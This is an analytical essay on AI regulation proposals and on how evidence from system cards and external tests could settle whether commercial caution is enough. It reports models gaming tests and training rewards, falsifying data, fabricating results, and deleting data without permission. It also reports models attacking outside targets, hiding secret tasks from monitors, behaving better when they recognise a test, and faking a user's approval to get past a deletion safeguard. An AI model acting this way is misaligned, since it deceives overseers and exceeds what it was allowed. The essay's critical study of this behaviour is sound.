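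The speed limit might be a waiting period before a developer could use a much more capable new model to build the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* gives the suggested length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve the security and alignment work first, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. This is real voluntary caution that delays a company in a close race by at least six weeks, but Amodei wants the law to require much more. He says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put everyone at risk.

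Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short and that the plan would not stop progress from becoming dramatically faster. A short wait helps only if evaluators can find the problems in that time. Ninety days might be enough to catch a model that cheats on tests, but OpenAI took about six weeks to deal with agents that were already visibly misbehaving, and it did so only after repeated warnings and a break-in.

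Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was its own draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has now promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. To settle the matter, Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

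### Licences and bans

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Altman proposed something like this to the US Senate in May 2023: a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Amodei's plan is close to licensing, since models would have to go through government testing. But he would have the government step in when a model presents an unacceptable risk, so the plan's effect depends heavily on what happens when nobody can tell whether the risk is unacceptable.

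Anthropic's tests already leave it unclear whether some models are dangerous. A developer could release such a model if the government had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to prove it safe. Drug companies also bear the burden of proof, since they have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. The choice between these rules may matter more than the choice of agency, because uncertain results will probably be common.

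The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would ban building or using superintelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules and could review models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charter.

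The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is close to the usual definition of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers models already on sale. A separate clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This clause describes the feared danger much better, but a developer might not know that its model had this ability until it was too late.

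The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. But Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their leaders want AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, according to Stanton.

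MIRI's plan would apply worldwide. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit, so the plan would hold developers well below what they could do nearly two years ago. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 of the H100 chips used to train AI (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building.

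Chips are a good target for controls because few factories can make them and a frontier developer needs thousands. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit would become less protective every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid some research into AI algorithms. Inspectors would find this ban far harder to enforce, since a researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

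Countries could regulate AI domestically before negotiating a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that this may be a good way to begin, although *AI 2040*, the same group's longer plan, puts international coordination first. Domestic rules would also give a government experience with inspections before it asked a rival to accept them.

### People who would die waiting

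Most of these measures would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many deaths.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, takes this cost very seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive will die of something. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing and people died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as

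(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any p below about 97%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most supporters of strict precautions want to build it later. The same assumptions can favour waiting. Suppose the risk is 20% today. About 4% of the world's people die in five years, so a five-year delay is worthwhile for people alive now if it cuts the risk below about 17%. A one-year delay only has to cut it to about 19.4%. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can also improve with time, and under many assumptions he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

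Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept much longer delays, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. The case for hurrying also weakens if superintelligence can't stop ageing, or if people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth.

Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how much safer it makes the technology. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, since current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. If he is right, the best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to be informative but not yet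 capable enough to take over. Nobody knows how long that period will last.

### How much is safety worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value American officials place on a reduction in risk that saves one life on average, about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that sum would justify spending about 5% of national income annually. Jones compares this with the covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

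Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the danger can be justified, even allowing for uncertainty about whether the spending would work, and even if people care nothing for future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion, or 1,500 times the $200 million a year that Anthropic has pledged as a minimum. The public's interest in safety may therefore far exceed any one developer's, although this compares a country with a company.

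Alignment research probably couldn't use $300 billion a year, because too few people know how to do it. Much of a sensible budget would have to go to other things, such as securing data centres, preparing for pandemics, and covering the income lost by slowing down. Jones's figure is best read as the most that precaution could cost and still be worthwhile. Most of the measures in the table would cost far less, though a long worldwide halt might not.

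### Power in too few hands

A government that can forbid AI models can abuse that power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary on the ban bill, takes the dangers of AI seriously but objects to letting one cabinet department decide which systems may proceed. A president could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. MIRI's plan raises the same worry on a larger scale, since governments would track every large collection of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan creates some routes to authoritarian rule.

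Amodei would try to limit the danger by requiring the government to follow a well-defined procedure, so that officials couldn't block a model arbitrarily or in secret. This would only partly solve the problem, because a president could still choose who runs the agency. But the government can intervene even without such a law, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Companies can plan around published rules, and can challenge a decision in court more easily when the law specifies what officials have to prove. Leaving the decision to developers also concentrates power, since Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the votes in a company that could build AGI.

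### Rules written by the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over its regulators. Some critics of AI regulation suspect the leading developers of wanting expensive rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Others expect capture to produce rules so weak that they only make the developers look responsible. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that companies could continue as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval".

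The same law could ruin a start-up with pages of compulsory paperwork and make no difference to how Anthropic trains its models. Lawmakers can protect start-ups by applying the rules only to developers that use enormous amounts of computing power, as Amodei proposed in June. Making the rules effective for large developers is harder. Westover and Sheffield argue that regulators don't know how to tell which models will be dangerous. If they're right, even an honest and independent agency would approve some that it shouldn't. Their argument favours broad limits, such as a cap on computing power, that don't require anyone to judge individual models.

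The companies' influence is also a reason to look closely at what they don't ask for. Amodei wrote in June that the transparency laws and data collection Anthropic had supported until then were "not enough", but had felt like all that was possible. Politicians decide what is possible partly by listening to companies such as Anthropic, so modest requests can make stricter rules less likely.

### China

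The most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues, who want to slow down more than almost anyone, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If American developers built two generations of models a year and waited 90 days after each, they could lose up to 180 days a year, which is about the whole lead. They would probably lose less, because they could do other useful work during the wait.

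Amodei would make up for the lost time by also slowing China. According to Stanton, he wants the United States to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, and protect American models from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves room for reasonable precautions. These estimates are hard to check because neither country's developers reveal their best models.

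Controls on chips may also make the third of Amodei's steps harder, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. The two governments have begun to talk, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. MIRI's agreement would need much more cooperation than a hotline, because the two countries would have to let inspectors into each other's data centres.

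How much the rivalry should count depends on which danger a person fears most. If the main fear is that an authoritarian state will use obedient AI to dominate others, there is good reason to protect the American lead, even at some risk. But that lead does little to protect against losing control of AI, because an American company could lose control of it too.

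## What evidence would tell the two positions apart?

Knowing how far commercial caution falls short would help a government decide how much delay to accept. An observation helps to decide between the two positions only if it is more likely under one than under the other. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, but this does not favor either position because both sides expected it. Optimists think developers have been careful enough, and most pessimists think the danger of extinction begins with systems more capable than any that exist today.

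### How far an observation should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the optimists are right ÷ chance if the pessimists are right).

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks the two positions are equally likely, and that the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe was 99% if the optimists are right and 95% if the pessimists are. Reaching that date without a catastrophe changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. The reader's confidence in the optimists rises from 50% to about 51%.

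Now suppose a developer finds a danger that customers can't see, and releases the model anyway because the remedy would take six months. Say the chance of learning about such a release within a year is 20% if the optimists are right and 80% if the pessimists are. The news is four times as likely if the pessimists are right, so the odds in favor of the optimists fall to 0.26 to 1, and the reader is now 79% confident that the pessimists are right.

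Someone who began 90% sure that the optimists were right would still be 69% sure after that release. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would lower that to 36%. Two bad decisions by the same chief executive should count for less than two independent pieces of evidence, because they are likely to share a cause.

By the same rule, a reader who began at 50% should become more confident that the optimists are right if a year passes without such a release and outsiders would probably have heard of one.

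### Six tests

The table lists questions on which the two positions lead to different expectations.

| Question | If commercial caution is enough | If it falls far short | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies pay to reduce risks that customers can't see? | Spending on these risks grows with the models' abilities | Money goes mainly to faults that customers or reporters notice | Audited figures for staff and computing power, divided by type of risk |
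| Do they stop before an incident or only after? | Many pauses follow a company's own tests | Most pauses follow public damage | A dated log of warnings, incidents and pauses |
| Do rivals match a pause or exploit it? | Rivals slow down, or customers wait | Rivals hurry and take the customers | Release dates, training runs and sales after each pause |
| Will insurers cover catastrophic harm? | Cover grows, and careful developers pay less | Insurers exclude it or can't tell developers apart | Policy limits, exclusions and prices |
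| Does hidden misbehaviour fall as fast as visible misbehaviour? | Both fall together | Visible misbehaviour falls faster | New tests by outsiders, and faults that people discover late |
| Does safety work keep pace with capability? | Safeguards are ready before the abilities that need them | The gap widens with each model | Time from a new ability to a working safeguard |

Spending on monitoring shows how hard these observations are to interpret. When OpenAI released Astra, it began monitoring for signs of misbehaviour when customers use the model with tools, at "significant compute cost". Few customers would notice if the monitoring stopped, so the spending is evidence for the optimists. But it began soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when pessimists would also expect the company to spend money on monitoring. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI were still paying for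 it after two years without a visible accident.

Both sides expect a company to stop after a public accident, so OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run when there had been no public accident. A fair count would also include the warnings that companies ignored, but outsiders rarely hear about those.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, so neither had much opportunity to exploit the other's pause. Testing whether rivals would exploit a pause requires a case in which one leading developer stops alone for several months and the others know it.

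Insurers' refusal to cover a catastrophe fits both positions, since no insurer could pay for one even if the chance were tiny. The premiums they charge for large accidents they could pay for would be better evidence. If insurers charged one developer half as much as another, and the developer with the lower premium went on to have fewer accidents, outsiders could evidently measure safety well enough to reward it.

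### Is hidden misbehaviour falling too?

Users, testers and monitoring software catch visible misbehaviour but miss hidden misbehaviour, so nobody can count the hidden kind directly. Researchers look for signs of it by testing models in unfamiliar ways, examining their internal activity, and measuring how well they can hide misbehaviour when told to. Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety.

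Visible misbehaviour has fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using 54,218 tasks from staff's past work with the company's coding agent. Astra and its predecessor, Sol, each redid the final step of every task in a simulation. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. However, the software flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

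Anthropic has seen a similar trend. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, estimates that Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, clearly lied about its own work in about 0.45% of training episodes, while Fable 5 did so in 0.20%. Cheating that earned a reward fell from between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models to 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. But models still attempted to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on a comparable set of tasks. Progress has also been uneven, since Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model.

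At the same time, models have become better at hiding what they do. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitoring software less to read. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than every other model at completing a secret task without a monitor noticing. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its successor has even stronger covert abilities. Researchers told the models to hide in tests like these, so the results measure how well models can hide, not how inclined they are to do so.

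This makes the fall in flags harder to interpret, because OpenAI judged the replayed tasks by reading the models' written reasoning. Suppose its software caught 90% of Sol's serious lapses but only 45% of Astra's. The 73 flags would then represent 81 lapses, and the 34 flags 76. Lapses would have fallen by only about 7%, although flags fell by 53%. The true difference in detection is probably smaller, since OpenAI finds that many highly destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning. But when a model deliberately does poor safety research, its actions can look like honest mistakes.

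Outside testers found both improvement and new problems. Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task, in which Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking challenge with what looked like an open internet connection. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly forbade it. OpenAI had found no such behaviour in its own test based on the July attack, so the problem appeared only in a test designed outside the company.

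Anthropic has also started using a tool that translates its models' internal activity into sentences. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one had won "in my runs", although it could not run the game. The tool's output indicated that the model was knowingly inventing the result. This is evidence that such fabrication happens, but Anthropic mostly examined conversations that already looked suspicious, so the example can't be used to compare how often different models do it.

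*GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on LessWrong, calls fewer lapses and better hiding ["exactly the scary combination"]. Pessimists would expect this pattern, but so would optimists who think a more capable model is better at everything, including hiding when asked to. Faults that people find only after months of use, or through an outside investigation, would separate the positions better. If these decline as quickly as the faults developers find before release, hidden misbehaviour is probably falling too.

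The recent record on problems discovered late is not encouraging. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal alignment tests, caught its models' recent security incidents. It has since raised its assessment of the risk that its models' own behaviour will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

Even a real fall in the rate of misbehaviour may not reduce the danger. At the rates in OpenAI's simulation, Sol would produce about 1,350 serious flags in a million tasks and Astra about 630. If people gave Astra three times as many tasks, it would produce about 1,900. Greater ability can also make each lapse more harmful. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic described that earlier model as its best-aligned by a significant margin and also as probably its greatest alignment risk so far.

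### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests designed to elicit blackmail and worse from its Haiku 4.5 model. The model had often written that it might be in a test, so the company said it didn't trust the results to represent real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

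Models have since become both better behaved and more likely to recognise tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 had improved on most measures of alignment, but that it mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found that another model that month, Mythos 5, showed signs of recognising tests, sometimes without saying so. When Opus 5 earned the company's best alignment score in July, Mowshowitz accepted that it might really be better aligned, but thought it looked more like "the best test taker".

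Bayes' rule shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens a good result as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a trustworthy model passes a test 99% of the time. An untrustworthy one passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always passes if it does. If the untrustworthy model never recognises tests, a pass is nearly ten times as likely from the trustworthy model. If the untrustworthy model recognises 90% of tests, it passes 91% of the time, and a pass is almost worthless as evidence. A failure is still informative, because the untrustworthy model fails nine times as often as the trustworthy one.

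Apollo similarly didn't consider Astra's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples included a mention of being in a test, depending on how long the model reasoned.

OpenAI tried to allow for the problem in its replayed tasks. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong essay, argues that Astra could have passed many of the published tests while only pretending to be aligned. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

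The judges may also have blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic did use Mythos 5 to judge Mythos 5.1, and found that Mythos 5.1 marked bad behaviour more leniently when told that a Claude model was responsible, though only by 0.1 points out of 10.

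Real work is a better place to look because a model has less reason to suspect a test there. Anthropic monitored its own internal use and found the new model working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, the model needed a user's approval before deleting something, so it made up a quotation from the user giving approval. The low rate is good news, but the monitoring software can count only the behaviour it detects.

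### Is safety work keeping pace?

While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of its exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then checked every exercise in which models operate a computer through its screen, and saw that about half either encouraged cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had tested the exercises on older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the openings, and hadn't rechecked old exercises after improving its methods.

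Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training and published its findings. It also released Mythos 5.1, which still cheated in about 15% of new tasks designed to reveal the problem. An optimist can point out that the company found the fault without an accident, but a pessimist can reply that training had already begun to reward cheating by then.

AI is also speeding up the research that safety work has to keep up with. Mowshowitz reports METR's November estimate that AI was making Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. At 1.9 times the old speed, a safeguard that still takes a year to develop would arrive after almost two years' worth of progress at the old pace. AI may speed up safety research just as much, so the useful comparison is between the two speedups.

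Developers' own thresholds should show when they are falling behind, but only if the thresholds are clear. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it judged that the model hadn't reached its threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress. The next day, it said in its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Mowshowitz thinks the current model had already met it and complains that Anthropic doesn't say what results on its biology and cybersecurity tests would have changed its mind.

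### Do pessimists make predictions that could fail?

Pessimists face the same complaint about their whole theory. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for predicting what superintelligent AI will do while predicting nothing testable about the systems that come before it. They ask for a theory that evidence from existing systems could contradict, and don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. The three have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world.

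Critics compare the pessimists' reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. That is possible, but without specific evidence of a plot, generosity is the better explanation. Likewise, they argue, a friendly AI system could be hiding hostile aims, but its friendliness isn't evidence that it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by current models, including cheating, flattery and blackmail in tests, as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, and rare ones. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but human vices are still worrying in a system that might become more powerful than any person. The stronger objection is that if blackmail in a test makes the pessimists more confident, its absence from a test that the model doesn't recognise as one should make them less confident.

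Pessimists can reply that a prediction tests a theory only against a rival that predicts something else. Two engineers may agree that a bridge will hold this year and disagree about whether it will survive the next great flood, so another year without a collapse supports neither of them. But the engineer who expects the bridge to fall should be able to name a crack that would appear first, or admit that the forecast rests on theory.

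*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the pessimists' arguments are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. It concludes that a person's estimate depends largely on their prior beliefs and whether they trust theory or experience more. The essay is optimistic that developers will solve alignment by improving successive systems.

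Some pessimists have predicted a specific safety problem. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the world, predicted that models would come to rely less on reasoning that people can read. Transformer reports that Astra reached this point months earlier than the scenario predicted. The forecast could have been wrong, so its success supports the worry that developers will lose a way of supervising their models. It is much weaker evidence that the models will have goals that include harming people.

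Optimists also need to make testable predictions. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and correct problems while AI systems can still resist control in only some circumstances. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company fixed one fault after another. But an optimist can describe any accident that people survive as part of this process of correction, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

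They also argue that training gives developers close control because it adjusts a model's whole network directly, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only through genes. "You do get what you train for," they write. Anthropic's password exercises fit that claim, since the model learned what the training rewarded and carried the habit into other tasks. But the exercises also fit what pessimists fear, because Anthropic hadn't meant to reward that habit.

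Both sides could make their theories easier to test by publishing probabilities for the same events. For example, they could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, an outside investigator will find serious misbehaviour in a released model that its developer had missed for at least three months. They could also estimate the chance that a leading developer will delay a finished model by six months because of a danger no customer has noticed. The forecasts would need to specify who decides whether each event has happened, and the investigators would need enough access to find out. Even then, the results would mostly concern companies and the models they can still control.
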